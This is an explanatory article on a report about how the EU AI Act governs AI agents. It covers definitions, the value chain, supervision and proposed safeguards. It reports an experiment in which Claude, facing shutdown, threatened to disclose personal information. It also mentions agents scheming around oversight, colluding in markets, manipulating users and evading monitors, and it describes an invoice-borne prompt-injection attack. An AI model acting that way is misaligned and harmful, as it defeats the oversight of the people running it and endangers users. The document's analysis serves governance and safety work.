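# Governing AI agents under the EU AI Act: The Future Society's "Ahead of the Curve"

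## The report and the law it interprets

*Ahead of the Curve: Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* is a report on how the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act applies to AI agents, which are systems that pursue complex goals with some autonomy and act in virtual or real environments. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, published it in June 2025. Its authors, Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet, reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and sorted the safeguards they found under the articles of the Act. They argue that the Act already covers agents, although legislators wrote it without agents in mind, through its rules for the AI models inside agents and its rules for high-risk uses. They also argue that everyone in the chain from the model's developer to the business that uses the finished agent should have duties, and that the developer has a particular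 responsibility.

The Future Society does advocacy as well as research. Its mission, according to its *Press Room*, is to "align AI through better governance", and it has advised decision-makers since 2014, according to its profile on Idealist, a listings site for nonprofits. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a short talk on the draft, Staes-Polet (2025) asked how the Act applies to agents and which measures people should adopt along the value chain. The report's proposals rest on expert judgement, because a literature review and interviews can identify safeguards that experts think sensible but cannot show that those safeguards work on a running agent.

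### What the authors mean by an agent

Oueslati and Staes-Polet define an agent in two ways. Technically, it is a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model with scaffolding. GPAI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build them into many different products. Scaffolding is the software that developers add to turn such a model into an agent, such as planning routines, memory and access to tools.

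Booking a flight shows what scaffolding adds. A language model alone can write a plausible itinerary. In an agent, the scaffolding sends the model the request and a list of tools it may use. The model produces an instruction to search for flights, the scaffolding runs the search and returns the results, and the model produces its next instruction. This loop continues until the agent buys a ticket or stops without buying one. Staes-Polet's examples of scaffolding are access to external tools and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it acts. The second example is slightly dated, since developers now train much of that reasoning into the model itself.

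The other definition is functional. As Gilmurray puts it in *Governing AI Agents*, a podcast episode that summarises the report, an agent is a system that autonomously pursues complex goals and takes actions in virtual or real environments. Staes-Polet broke this down into two abilities, autonomous long-term planning and interaction with the world.

The technical definition sets up the legal argument, because it splits an agent into a model and a surrounding system, which the Act regulates separately. The functional definition explains why agents might be dangerous. Neither comes from the Act, which has no category for agents. The European Commission, in guidance from its AI Act service desk, notes that people use the word "agent" loosely for different kinds of artefact. It finds broad agreement only that an agent must process input from its environment and execute actions that may affect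 that environment. This description is broader than the report's definitions, since a program could meet it without planning far ahead or pursuing a complex goal.

"Ahead of the Curve" claims that agents amplify dangers AI already posed and also create new ways to cause harm. Long-term planning lets an agent take many steps with few human checks. An early mistake can then spread through all the later steps, and an agent whose aims have diverged from its user's has the opportunity to act on them. Gilmurray's summary gives the example of scheming to get around oversight.

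An AI agent that can act in the world can cause harm without a person acting on its output first. A chatbot's poor investment advice has no effect until somebody follows it, but an agent with access to financial accounts can place the orders itself, faster than anyone could step in. The authors imagine several agents colluding in a market and causing a flash crash, a sudden collapse in prices. They also expect manipulation, an older danger, to grow. An agent might build up emotional dependence in a user and then exploit it.

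These were mostly scenarios when the report appeared, but two experiments that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published later the same month are relevant to them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a law article that builds on the report and shares one of its authors, describes both. In one, Claude worked inside a simulated company with access to its emails and an instruction to advance a broad goal. The emails revealed that managers planned to shut Claude down. It reasoned that it could not advance the goal offline and threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. In the other, Claude ran a real vending machine in Anthropic's office. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts when employees pressed for them, and ended the month at a loss. A later version did better there, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it gave away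 a PlayStation and lost over $1,000.

The blackmail experiment more closely matches the report's concern about planning, though its setting was staged. The vending machine experiment involved real goods and money, but the sums were trivial. Neither experiment shows how likely a flash crash is. Together they make the two features hard to dismiss as speculative, because in both cases the trouble came from a series of actions, and a check on any single answer could easily have missed it.

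The report describes the market as of early 2025. According to Gilmurray, it cited an index in which about half of the agents had appeared in the second half of 2024 and almost three quarters worked on computer use or software tasks. The best agents it cited scored 27% on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, while people scored 92%. By 2026, Gardhouse and colleagues were describing agents as mainstream tools for writing software and running business activities.

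### The model, the system and the two chapters

The European Commission proposed the Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in April 2021. It entered into force in August 2024, so about half of the agents in that index arrived after legislators had finished the text. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that its core combines outright bans with a regime modelled on EU product safety law, under which producers must assess a product against legal requirements before selling it. Lawmakers added separate rules for GPAI models late in the negotiations, so the Act now mainly regulates two things, AI systems and GPAI models.

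Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. It may also adapt after deployment. A model alone is not an AI system. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model is a component that becomes a system once a developer adds others, such as a user interface. If the finished system can still serve a variety of purposes, it is a GPAI system under Article 3(66).

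**Chapter V** governs GPAI models. Every company that places one on the EU market must keep technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on the model, with some exceptions for open-source releases. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to GPAI models with systemic risk. These models match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so they could cause large-scale harm to the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

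Capabilities are hard to measure, so Article 51 uses computing power as a stand-in. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a computer. A developer above this threshold may argue that its model lacks such capabilities, and the Commission may add a model below it to the class. For models in the class, Article 55 requires developers to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

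**Chapter III** governs high-risk AI systems. Article 6 classifies a system as high-risk in two cases, neither of which depends on computing power. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by EU safety legislation listed in Annex I, and that legislation requires an outside assessment, as it does for some medical devices and machinery. The second is when the system's intended use falls within one of eight areas listed in Annex III, including education, employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task.

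A company that supplies a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its data, document it, and design it so that it can keep logs and people can oversee it. The system must also have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, most of the Act's substantive obligations apply to high-risk systems, so it is especially important which systems count as high-risk.

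For Annex III, that boundary depends on the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A program marketed to employers for ranking job applicants is high-risk. A writing assistant built on the same model usually is not, even though a recruiter could paste in CVs and ask it to rank them. The test works better for a product with a single use than for an agent that can do many different tasks.

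The Act also distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private, non-professional purposes. Suppose one company trains a model, a software firm turns it into a recruitment agent, and a bank uses that agent to hire staff. The company is the model provider, the software firm is the system provider, and the bank is the deployer. Together they make up the value chain.

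One company can hold more than one of these roles. OpenAI is both model provider and system provider when it sells an agent that runs on its own model. When separate companies hold the roles, their obligations differ. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also distinguishes the provider of an agent from the provider of its model. The Act covers any provider that places a model or system on the EU market, including providers based outside Europe.

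Under Article 25, a business that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate with that business, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The two chapters now run on very different schedules. When the report came out in June 2025, the high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changing that date, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament adopted the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the final text as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July, which the EU's Official Journal published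 on 24 July. The regulation entered into force three days later.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of GPAI model providers (Chapter V) | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk rules for Annex III uses (Chapter III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for regulated products (Chapter III) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

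According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, the delay occurred because the harmonised standards and notified bodies needed for the high-risk rules were not ready. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that turn a general requirement, such as robustness, into something an engineer can check. A company that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. Notified bodies are the independent organisations that governments designate to carry out assessments.

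The amendment also narrowed the high-risk class. An AI component that only adds convenience, assists users or optimises performance in a regulated product no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Some agents in machines or medical equipment may therefore fall outside rules that could have applied to them when Oueslati and Staes-Polet were writing.

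The dates in Chapter V did not change. Providers of new GPAI models have had duties since 2 August 2025, while those with models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, require its provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendment added a further chapter of AI Office powers, Articles 75a to 75d, in force since 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a company that does not end a breach can now owe a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

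In December 2026, the report's two legal routes do not yet apply equally. A firm that sells a recruitment agent has no Chapter III duties for another year, and neither does the bank that uses it. Both must still follow the Act's bans and transparency rules and support AI literacy among their staff. The company that trained the underlying model already answers to the AI Office. Oueslati and Staes-Polet wanted responsibility to be shared along the whole chain, but for now the delay leaves most of the legal responsibility with the model's developer.

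## The legal argument that the Act covers agents

Oueslati and Staes-Polet build their case from rules that lawmakers wrote for AI in general. As Gilmurray summarises it, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent meets the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1).
2. An agent is more than the model inside it, because scaffolding counts as the kind of added component that makes a model a system under Recital 97.
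3. Autonomy and access to tools increase systemic risk. Recital 110 names both as factors.
4. The provider of a GPAI model with systemic risk must therefore assess and mitigate the systemic risks of agents that run on its model, even when another company builds them. This duty comes from Article 55(1)(b).
5. If the agent's intended purpose is high-risk, Chapter III applies to the agent as well.

In its service desk FAQ *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission agrees that the definitions of an AI system and a GPAI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", so both sets of rules apply. Its only qualification is that agents "typically" contain a GPAI model.

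The claim about model providers needs more support than a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty. Article 55(1)(b) provides that support because it covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, its placing on the market or its use. Running an agent is a way of using the model, regardless of who wrote the scaffolding. The FAQ also points to Annex XIII(e), which is part of the binding text and allows the Commission to consider a model's autonomy and tools when deciding whether to designate it as a model with systemic risk. A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations could therefore be designated partly because it works well as an agent.

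In his talk, Staes-Polet gave the example of AutoGPT, a program that turns other companies' models into agents, and said that the model providers "also need to be held liable". Article 55 obliges these providers to assess and reduce risks, but leaves compensation for damage to other laws. It also covers only large-scale harm. An agent that unfairly rejects one job applicant harms that person but does not pose a systemic risk, so the applicant's protection has to come from Chapter III.

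Oueslati and Staes-Polet give two examples of agents that Chapter III could cover. One is a political campaign agent that targets individual voters, writes persuasive messages and coordinates them across platforms. It fits Annex III well because point 8 lists systems intended to influence how people vote. The other is a tutor that forms a close bond with a student and then steers the student towards harmful content. It fits less well because the danger comes from the emotional bond, which does not affect the classification. Point 3 covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes in educational institutions, so a school's tutoring agent would be high-risk if it graded pupils' progress, but a companion app that a teenager uses at home probably would not be.

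The Act's prohibitions are also relevant to the tutor. In its FAQ, the Commission singles out Article 5(1)(a) and (b), the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, as particularly relevant to agents. These bans apply whatever the system's intended purpose, and complying with them may require safeguards in the agent's design.

### One office agent in three situations

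Suppose a software firm builds a general office agent on another company's systemic-risk model and sells the agent to a bank. The agent can read email, open files, fill in spreadsheets and send messages. The model provider's duties under Chapter V are the same in every version of this example, but the duties of the firm and the bank vary greatly.

**The bank uses the agent to draft letters.** If the firm sells the agent for correspondence, its intended purpose is outside Annex III and Chapter III does not apply. The firm must still comply with the bans in Article 5. Article 50 may also require it to make sure people know they are dealing with AI and to mark the text the agent generates. The bank has few duties beyond supporting AI literacy among its staff.

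**The bank uses the agent to rank job applicants.** Point 4 of Annex III lists systems intended for recruitment, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. The exemption for narrow procedural tasks is unlikely to apply, because under Article 6(3) an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, and ranking applicants on their personal data normally involves profiling. If the firm advertised the agent for hiring, the firm must meet all the Chapter III duties from December 2027. The bank, as deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, keep its logs and inform the people it affects.

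But if the firm advertised the agent only for letters and the bank's HR department decided to use it for hiring, the bank becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c) because it changed the intended purpose. The bank must then document and test an agent it did not build, and the firm has to help. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the 2026 amendment specifies that the firm must hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing.

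The firm sells the agent with a notice that excludes all high-risk uses. If the notice is effective, the firm has no Chapter III duties and no duty to help a bank that uses the agent to rank applicants anyway. The bank becomes the provider and has no right under Article 25(2) to the firm's documentation. The legal burden thus moves from the firm, which understands the agent, to a bank that may not.

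This is a realistic scenario. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers of general-purpose systems were already excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable use policies. In the CEE Legal Matters version of the article, Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, called the rule on changed purposes a potential "massive time bomb" because companies could become providers of high-risk systems without realising it.

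It is unclear how much use it takes to change a system's purpose. A recruiter who pastes in ten CVs one afternoon, against the firm's terms, might only be misusing the agent. A department that does it for every vacancy has in effect given the agent a new purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify this.

### Whether a notice can exclude high-risk uses

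Oueslati and Staes-Polet doubt that a blanket exclusion works. According to Gilmurray, they ask how a provider could define such an exclusion non-arbitrarily and enforce it technically.

The office agent shows why both are hard. Summarising a document is ordinary office work, but summarising a CV is close to evaluating the candidate. Banning the agent from handling CVs would also stop employees from improving their own. If the provider bans only the ranking of candidates, it has to recognise ranking when it happens, and a user can split the job into harmless steps, such as extracting the years of experience from each file, putting them in a spreadsheet and sorting the column. An agent that works through long sequences of small actions is especially easy to use this way, even without meaning to evade a rule.

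The European Commission gave its own answer in paragraph 12 of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), which covers systems with many purposes. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose and the system as high-risk, particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. Limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials.

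Under this draft, the firm's notice fails if its website also shows a manager using the agent to compare candidates. The notice probably succeeds if the contract, manual and advertising all describe the same restricted product. The draft also changes the outcome of the letter-writing example. If the firm sells its product as an agent for any office task and excludes no uses, the agent is high-risk from the start. On a literal reading, this includes the copy that a customer uses only for letters.

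Smith (2026), in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, called this a consequential clarification. Dantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, reports that large model providers objected to it. They argue that almost any general-purpose model can perform some high-risk task, so the paragraph would put nearly all of them in the high-risk class. Dantas, who sits on the forum that advises the Commission on the Act, thinks this misreads the text. In his reading, a system becomes high-risk when its provider presents it as able to do anything, unless the provider genuinely limits it. He adds that providers can clearly impose limits, since they already train their models to refuse requests for help with bombs.

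Dantas is right about the wording, but the comparison with bombs is weaker. A request for bomb-making instructions is usually recognisable from its content. Ranking applicants looks like a lot of legitimate office work, and it is high-risk because of the decision somebody will base on it. The draft partly avoids this difficulty because its test is mainly how a provider describes its product, and it does not expressly require the product to block excluded uses. It therefore offers a workable way to define an exclusion but adds little to what Oueslati and Staes-Polet said about enforcement.

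A provider could also challenge the paragraph in court. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and Article 3(13) treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as something outside that purpose. Inferring an intended purpose from a provider's silence, partly because a use is foreseeable, blurs that distinction. But Article 75(2) of the *EU AI Act* refers to GPAI systems that deployers can use directly "for at least one purpose that is classified as high-risk", so lawmakers expected some general-purpose products to have high-risk uses. The guidelines cannot settle the matter, since they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission scheduled the final version for the end of 2026.

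### General-purpose agents, modified models and Annex III

The report lists questions that Oueslati and Staes-Polet could not answer from the text of the Act, including when an agent counts as a GPAI system. Under Recital 100, this depends on the range of purposes the agent can serve, so the office agent would qualify. If the firm removed its access to email and files and let it only book meeting rooms, it probably would not qualify, even though it would still run on the same model. Between these extremes, they consider the classification uncertain because a provider can configure an agent to restrict what it does.

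The Commission does not address this question in its FAQ. The answer does not affect the model provider, whose duties under Article 55 are the same either way. It matters more to the system provider than it did in 2025, because under the draft guidelines the provider of a general product must take active steps to keep it out of the high-risk class. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) also calls general-purpose and agentic systems a particular challenge, since their intended purpose and risk class can be harder to identify, and a system can move into a higher tier when somebody modifies it or uses it in a new setting.

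If building an agent modifies the model inside it, the firm in the example might become a model provider and take on Chapter V duties. The Commission largely settled this question in its July 2025 guidelines on GPAI models, which give a rule of thumb. A company that modifies another company's model becomes a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25.

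Scaffolding involves no training, so a firm that adds only planning routines, memory and tools stays far below the threshold. A firm that fine-tunes the model on a few thousand examples of office work also stays far below it. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) likewise treats fine-tuners and integrators as separate actors in the value chain.

The rule is easy to apply, but it fits awkwardly with Recital 110. Computing power measures how much a company has trained a model, and an agent can become more dangerous without any training, for example when a developer connects it to a payment system. The model provider has a duty to assess systemic risk but may not know about the connection, and the developer who made it has no such duty. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when somebody combines the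 model with particular tools in a particular environment.

The authors also ask whether Annex III needs an update for agents. Even without agents, the list can be difficult to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 AI uses, published in 2023 while the Act was still a proposal, in which nearly 40% had no conclusive classification. They add that it is unclear, for example, whether an agent that trains a company's employees on the job falls under vocational training, or whether an agent that analyses leases becomes high-risk when a court case depends on one of them.

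Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses to Annex III without new legislation. Among the criteria it must consider is how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it, which suits agents well. However, the Commission can add a use only within the eight existing areas, and only if the risk is at least equivalent to that of the uses already listed. It could add a new kind of tutoring agent under education, but it could not easily add the trading agents that might cause a flash crash in the report's scenarios, because financial trading is not one of the areas. For those, the Act relies on the model provider's assessment of systemic risk, unless Parliament and the Council amend the list. In its draft guidelines, the Commission mentions the power and an annual review of the list but proposes no additions for agents.

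### Who supervises which agent

In the report's map of supervision, who supervises an agent depends on whether the same company developed the model and the agent. If it did, the AI Office supervises the agent, whatever its risk class. According to Recital 161, lawmakers chose this arrangement to avoid overlapping powers. If another company built the agent, the national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with EU law, supervises it. In Gilmurray's account of the map, that authority must also cooperate with the AI Office when the agent is high-risk.

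That last point is broader than the Act. Article 75(2) requires cooperation only for GPAI systems that deployers can use directly for a high-risk purpose, and only when the authority has sufficient reason to think the system breaks the rules. An agent that can only rank applicants is high-risk but is not a GPAI system, so the national authority can handle it alone.

The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept this basic division and strengthened the AI Office's role in it. The change began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

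| Agent | Supervisor under the original Act | Supervisor since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same company provides model and agent | AI Office | AI Office alone, with exceptions |
| Two companies in one corporate group provide them | National authority | AI Office alone, with exceptions |
| Unrelated company builds the agent | National authority, which cooperates with the AI Office on some GPAI systems | Unchanged |
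| Agent is part of a very large online platform or search engine | Depends on who built the model and the agent | AI Office alone |

The exceptions leave national authorities in charge of some agents even when one company made both the model and the agent. They cover agents related to products under the safety laws in Annex I, agents for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. According to the regulation's preamble, national authorities should keep responsibility in particular where a sector has its own supervisor.

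The AI Office's exclusive power also extends only to the provider's own corporate group. If OpenAI sells an office agent to a bank, the AI Office supervises OpenAI, and a national authority supervises how the bank uses the agent. A national authority that suspects OpenAI of an infringement cannot take enforcement action against it under the Act, but can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

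Two recruitment agents with the same functions and underlying model can therefore have different supervisors. The AI Office supervises both the agent and the model if OpenAI builds the agent, but only the model if a software firm builds the agent, in which case a national authority supervises the agent. When the software firm's agent treats applicants unfairly, the national authority has to work out whether the fault lies in the firm's scaffolding or in the model, which it has no power over. Under Article 75(3), it can ask the AI Office for information about the model if it cannot finish its investigation without it, and the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

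## The measures proposed for each actor

When an agent causes harm, it is hard to say which company should be held responsible, because several contributed to what it did. Oueslati and Staes-Polet call this the "many hands" problem. In Gilmurray's account, each party also knows something the others don't. The model provider understands the technology, the system provider understands the product and its setting, and the deployer sees what the agent does as it runs. For example, a bank using an agent can see that it paid the wrong supplier but cannot retrain the model, and the company that trained the model may never hear about the payment.

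Oueslati and Staes-Polet therefore give each actor a part in every safeguard. Model providers build the basic infrastructure for safety and compliance, system providers adapt it to their own agent, and deployers operate the agent within the rules and report problems back. Each actor has less work than the one before it. Staes-Polet said in his talk that deployers mostly need to fill in a form for risk identification.

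The report assigns model providers the largest share of the measures because they have the most expertise and money. It cites Recital 101, which gives them "a particular role and responsibility" in the value chain because many companies build on the same model and need to understand it to integrate it and meet their own obligations. That reason supports a duty to share information, but not a duty to build monitoring tools or shutdown mechanisms for other companies' agents. Article 55 can support such a duty where the risk is systemic. Otherwise, the argument for it is one of policy, since a safeguard that the model provider builds once can serve every agent that runs on the model.

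Responsibility could also be assigned according to who can see a risk rather than who has the most resources. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a brief for the Mila research institute, Nugteren takes this approach to risks that arise when agents interact. Model providers would document what they know about such interactions and state which ones they have not tested. System providers and deployers, who see the agent in its real setting, would do most of the testing there. The two principles conflict for a small software firm, which can see much of what the agent does but has few resources. The report acknowledges that detailed testing places a heavy technical burden on such firms.

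### A banking agent and the ten measures

Suppose a software firm uses another company's systemic-risk model to build an agent that pays bills for a bank's customers. When a customer forwards an invoice, the agent reads it, checks the balance and instructs the bank's payment system to transfer the money. Paying bills is not an Annex III use, so Chapter III does not apply, and the Act does not require most of the tasks that the report proposes for the firm and the bank.

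The table lists the tasks the report assigns to each actor beside the closest provisions of the Act. Articles 9 to 27 and Article 72 apply only if the agent is high-risk. Article 53 applies to providers of GPAI models, and Article 55 only to those whose models pose systemic risk.

| Measure | Closest provisions | Model provider | System provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Arts 9, 27, 55 | Maps broad routes to harm | Writes detailed scenarios for its agent | Assesses effects on people's rights |
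| Risk evaluation | Arts 9, 55 | Runs benchmarks | Tests the specific use | Applies a basic evaluation framework |
| Agent identifiers and agent cards | Arts 13, 50, 53 | Builds the identifier infrastructure | Adds identifiers and writes the card | Checks that they work |
| Real-time monitoring | Arts 26, 55, 72 | Builds tools and suggests alert thresholds | Tunes the thresholds | Watches, reports problems, suspends the agent |
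| Activity logs | Arts 12, 19, 26 | Builds the logging infrastructure | Decides what to log and for how long | Keeps the logs |
| Acceptable use policies | Arts 13, 53 | Sets broad rules | Adds rules for its agent | Follows them |
| Refusal of harmful sequences | Arts 9, 55 | Builds the core filters | Adds filters for its field | Reviews their performance |
| Emergency shutdown | Arts 14, 55 | Builds the mechanism and a reporting link to authorities | Installs it and writes the protocol | Tests it, trains staff, records shutdowns |
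| Approval checkpoints | Arts 4, 14, 26 | Builds the infrastructure | Chooses the triggers and review process | Ensures that reviewers are competent |
| Permission management | Art 14 | Builds the permission system | Sets the permissions the job needs | Reviews them against actual use |

### Risk assessment

To identify risks, the report proposes detailed threat modelling, which means listing the specific ways an agent could cause harm given its setting, its permissions and the software it can reach. The report's own banking example is an agent that makes many high-value transactions quickly. The model provider can foresee in general terms that a model might obey instructions hidden in a document. Only the firm that builds the agent knows that it reads invoices from strangers, so that firm can write a more useful scenario, in which a fraudster hides text in an invoice telling the agent to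 pay a different account. The bank using the agent can add which customers would miss their rent as a result.

Evaluation means estimating how likely and how severe each harm is. The report suggests automated benchmarks and red teaming, in which experts try to make the agent misbehave. It also notes that developers can game benchmarks and that testing standards for agents are lacking. An agent that does well on GAIA, one of the benchmarks it mentions, might still pay a forged invoice. The firm would learn more by connecting a copy of the agent to dummy accounts, sending it forged invoices and counting how many it pays. But that takes specialists, whom a small firm may not employ.

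### Transparency

**Agent identifiers** show that an action came from an AI agent and which agent it was. They can be metadata, watermarks or cryptographic proofs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and colleagues, separates several functions that an identifier could support. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent. Identity binding links that copy to a real person or company. Certification verifies claims about it, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy it has, and lets someone revoke those claims later. With these in place, a bank that received a suspicious transfer could find out whose agent sent it and whether that agent was authorized to pay that amount. Nugteren considers the techniques immature and recommends pilots before anyone writes them into standards.

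The law requires less. Article 50 obliges the firm to tell customers that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, but it has been less certain whether the duty also covers an agent's actions. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50 of the EU AI Act* gives the example of likes and shares on social media, which people could mistake for human opinion. According to Nugteren, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat exchanges of actions as interaction, and an agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever it is likely to meet a person. The payment agent would therefore have to identify itself as AI in an email to a supplier's staff, but it would not have to prove which agent it was.

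The report also proposes **agent cards**, standard information sheets that describe an agent's capabilities, limitations and intended use. A card for the payment agent might state that it handles only invoices in euros and does not assess borrowers. This would also help define the agent's intended purpose.

**Real-time monitoring** gives the bank a live view of its agents and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Useful metrics include the number of agents running, how long each has worked unsupervised, how many transactions it has made and whether it has opened sensitive data. Thresholds can vary with context, so a burst of payments on the last day of the month need not trigger an alert. "Ahead of the Curve" also calls for monitoring that catches agents acting together, which is harder. Nugteren cites the flash crash of 2010, when a single sell order set off reactions among trading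 algorithms and briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, although no individual system malfunctioned. Alerts set for each algorithm separately could have missed it. An agent might also avoid detection by learning to imitate human activity.

**Activity logs** record an agent's inputs, outputs and calls to other software, and perhaps its internal reasoning. Investigators need these logs to work out what went wrong and who is liable. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that issues a refund in a few seconds. The company may later have to show which model ran, what data it used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it.

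Even with good logs, it may be impossible to tell what caused a failure. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues of failures in multi-agent systems. The best AI tools identified the agent responsible in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%. Newer models may well do better, but the task was also hard for human experts, who needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain.

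Logs also create the report's hardest trade-off, between privacy and visibility. A record of someone's bills can reveal an illness, a debt or a political donation. Providers may attract customers by promising to log very little, but then anyone overseeing the agent can't see some of what it did. Oueslati and Staes-Polet mention data trusts, in which a separate body controls access to the data, and rules that let only certain people see certain logs. Both limit who can look, but the conflict remains because an investigator still has to read the private material. The payment agent is an easier case than most, since the bank already holds the transaction records. The bank could seal the agent's reasoning and the invoices' contents until an incident justified opening them.

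**Acceptable use policies** state what an agent may and may not do. The model provider might ban fraud, while a firm building on the model might ban payments to new recipients without the customer's confirmation. Article 53 and Annex XII already require the provider to tell such firms which acceptable use policies apply. These policies bind the people who agree to them, so stopping the agent itself requires technical controls.

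### Technical controls

An ordinary content filter checks one output at a time. The payment agent could pass every check and still empty an account, for example by adding a new recipient, raising the daily limit and then sending 40 transfers of €500. "Ahead of the Curve" proposes filters that examine the whole sequence of actions, and perhaps the agent's plan, and stop the agent before the harm is complete. It describes this as technically very difficult, particularly when the filter must interpret a long chain of reasoning. The filter would also need context, because a landlord paying 40 tradespeople after a flood produces almost the same pattern as the theft. A filter strict enough to stop every theft would also block the landlord's payments.

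Emergency shutdown is the last resort, and either a person or an automatic alert can trigger it. Cutting the power could leave a batch of payments half finished, so "Ahead of the Curve" recommends a controlled shutdown. The system first cuts the agent's access to outside tools, then saves the agent's state for investigators and, if possible, switches to a safe fallback. For the bank, the fallback might be a queue of unpaid invoices that staff process by hand. The report also recommends options between full operation and full shutdown, because a bank will hesitate to intervene if it can only stop everything.

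### Human oversight

At an approval checkpoint, the agent has to stop until a person allows it to continue, much as banks already ask customers to confirm large transfers. The trigger might be the size of a payment, the time since anyone last checked the agent, or an attempt to open sensitive data. Finding triggers that track real danger is difficult. Payment size is easy to measure, but a fraudster may first test a scam with a payment too small to trigger the checkpoint, such as €90.

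The other problem is how often the agent should stop for human review. If it makes 10,000 payments a day and stops at 5% of them, staff have 500 to review, which takes about 17 hours at two minutes each. Fewer checkpoints would let more bad payments through, but too many slow the agent down and cause alert fatigue, so reviewers approve requests without reading them. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes this worse. "Ahead of the Curve" recommends that deployers make sure reviewers have enough AI literacy to decide well. Training may reduce automation bias, but it does little to help a reviewer who has 500 cases to clear in a day.

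Permission management relies less on constant attention. "Ahead of the Curve" borrows the idea from mobile phones, on which an app must ask before it uses the camera or location. An agent would likewise receive access only to the tools and data it needs, perhaps through a credential that works for one task. The bank could issue a credential that authorises payment to one recipient, up to a set amount, and then expires. A confused agent could not empty an account with it. The credential would not help if the agent had copied the recipient from a forged invoice, so a person or another system would still have to check where the details came from.

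### If the agent also scores loan applicants

If the firm added a feature that used customers' payment histories to score their loan applications, the feature would fall under point 5(b) of Annex III, which covers systems intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. Much of what the report proposes would then become compulsory for the firm and the bank from 2 December 2027.

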